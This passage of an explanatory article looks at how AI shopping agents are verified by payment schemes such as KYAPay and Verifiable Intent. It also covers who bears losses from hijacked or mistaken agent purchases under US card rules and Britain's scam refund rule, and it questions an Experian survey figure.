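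These schemes overlap but have different purposes. KYAPay mainly identifies the agent, its platform and its user, according to FinTech Global's *Experian adds Akamai to AI agent trust ecosystem* (2026). Verifiable Intent is meant to show whether the customer authorised the purchase and whether the agent followed instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, is using Google's and Mastercard's work as a starting point. EMVCo's draft would address the running-total problem by letting companies look up and update a customer's budget across several purchases.

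The schemes don't yet recognise one another's checks. On 10 September Ant International (2026), a payments company, began working with Visa and Mastercard on common principles for KYA, but each will keep its own process for verifying agents and approving payments. Vaughn (2026) notes in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard* that the plan has no specifications, governance or timeline. Until the networks agree, a company that makes an agent may have to register it several times.

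Registration also has a limit that agreement wouldn't remove. A network can confirm that it knows an agent, but Birch argues that this is not portable, legally recognised proof of who is behind it. A shop learns very little from a valid signature if the agent's owner is a shell company.

### The 91% confidence figure

Experian's report puts confidence in KYA at 91% "among respondents using the capability". Burrows leaves out that condition in her summary, so a reader could easily conclude that 91% of all businesses trust KYA.

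Experian doesn't say how many companies use KYA. It is not among the five most common security measures in the report, and 27% of companies used the fifth. If HarrisX included KYA in the same list, at most about 55 companies used it. The number could be far lower, because 10 out of 11 also rounds to 91%. With 22 users, the margin of error would be about 12 points.

KYA's score doesn't set it apart from the other controls on the chart, which all scored between 84% and 93%. Experian ran the survey the same month it launched Agent Trust, so few respondents can have had long experience with this kind of product.

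### Whom consumers would hold responsible

Experian asked consumers who should reimburse fraud losses. The most common answer was the bank (24%), followed by the retailer or platform (22%), shared responsibility (19%) and the payment provider (14%). Only 5% thought the individual should bear the loss, 4% chose the government and 12% weren't sure. The small gap between banks and retailers could be due to chance.

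The survey question was about fraud in general, and the published answers have no category for the company that makes an AI agent, so they can't show whether people would blame OpenAI, rather than their bank, for a Dot's mistake. Respondents also didn't have to consider what their choice might cost them, although banks and shops can cover refunds by raising fees and prices.

According to the report, 86% of consumers expect businesses to "respond to" fraud and security concerns. Burrows summarizes this as consumers expecting businesses to take responsibility for protecting them, which is a much larger commitment.

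### What U.S. law covers

American federal law protects consumers well against unauthorised payments. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised charges. With a debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing, and $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report unauthorised payments within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows them.

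Customers have weaker protection for payments they authorise. Someone tricked into sending a bank transfer generally has no federal right to a refund. Credit card holders can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, but federal debit card rules don't include an equivalent right, so debit card users depend on the card networks' own rules.

| What happens | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
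| A thief gives the customer's stolen card details to his own agent | Unauthorised, so she owes at most $50 | Unauthorised, so her share depends on how soon she reports it |
| A criminal hijacks her agent and buys gift cards | Unclear, because she gave the agent some authority to buy | Unclear, because she gave the agent access to her account |
| Her agent pays a fake shop that never delivers | She can dispute the charge | She depends on the card network's rules |
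| Her agent buys the wrong headphones from a genuine shop | She may have only the shop's returns policy | She may have only the shop's returns policy |

The second row shows how agents make the law harder to apply. Under the debit card rules, a payment is unauthorised if another person makes it without actual authority and the customer gains nothing from it. But a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave that person her card or login, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting the person's payments. For example, if she lends her card to a nephew and he spends too much, she bears the loss.

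An AI agent isn't a person in this sense. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that existing U.S. law can't hold an agent legally responsible. A customer could lose her money if a court compared her hijacked agent to the nephew, but the bank would have to refund her if the court compared it to a stolen card. The stolen-card comparison seems fairer, since regulators already treat a payment as unauthorised when a criminal tricks a customer into giving up her login and uses it. Until courts or regulators decide, her protection remains "murky", as Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) puts it.

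Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa plans to handle disputes over agents' purchases with essentially the same rules as any others. That gives customers a familiar process, but the rules don't clearly cover cases where an authorised agent buys the wrong thing and it is delivered as ordered. Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The airline and the hotel have provided what the agent ordered, and nobody has committed fraud.

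Such cases could also make first-party fraud easier. A customer who regrets a purchase can blame the agent, and the bank may struggle to tell that excuse from a genuine error. Fortune reports that banks are worried about such fraud claims. OpenAI's fingerprint check gives banks evidence that the customer approved the order, but that evidence could also count against an honest customer if the agent's summary didn't mention that a ticket was nonrefundable.

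Wagman suggests assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose agents' mistakes cost an average of 40 cents per purchase, and the agent's maker could prevent half of them with a check that costs 5 cents. A customer could prevent the same mistakes by spending two minutes rereading each order, but that would cost her 67 cents if her time is worth $20 an hour. The maker should do the checking, but it has little financial reason to if the customer bears the whole loss.

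The card industry promoted chip cards in a similar way, by making whichever side had not adopted the technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud. An enforcement attorney from New York said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. This rule is reasonable when a customer sets a clear limit and the agent exceeds it, but it would be harder to apply when a customer asks for "something nice" and doesn't like the result.

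### Britain's refund rule

Britain has already moved much of the cost of scams from customers to banks. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic bank transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse to refund grossly negligent customers, with exceptions for vulnerable people.

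Victims have clearly benefited. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, reported that firms returned nearly 90% of the money lost in eligible cases during the first months. The effect on fraud is less clear, because recorded scam losses rose in 2025 but refunds also encourage victims to report scams. Since the receiving bank now shares the cost of refunds, the rule should at least encourage banks to look for criminals among their own account holders.

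The rule would do little for most people whose agents make mistakes. It doesn't cover card payments, which both OpenAI's and Meta's agents use, or ordinary disputes with a genuine shop. It also applies when a criminal has deceived the customer, and was not written with deceived software in mind. A British traveller whose agent sent a bank transfer to a fake headphone shop might have to argue that she was deceived, even though she never saw the deception herself.
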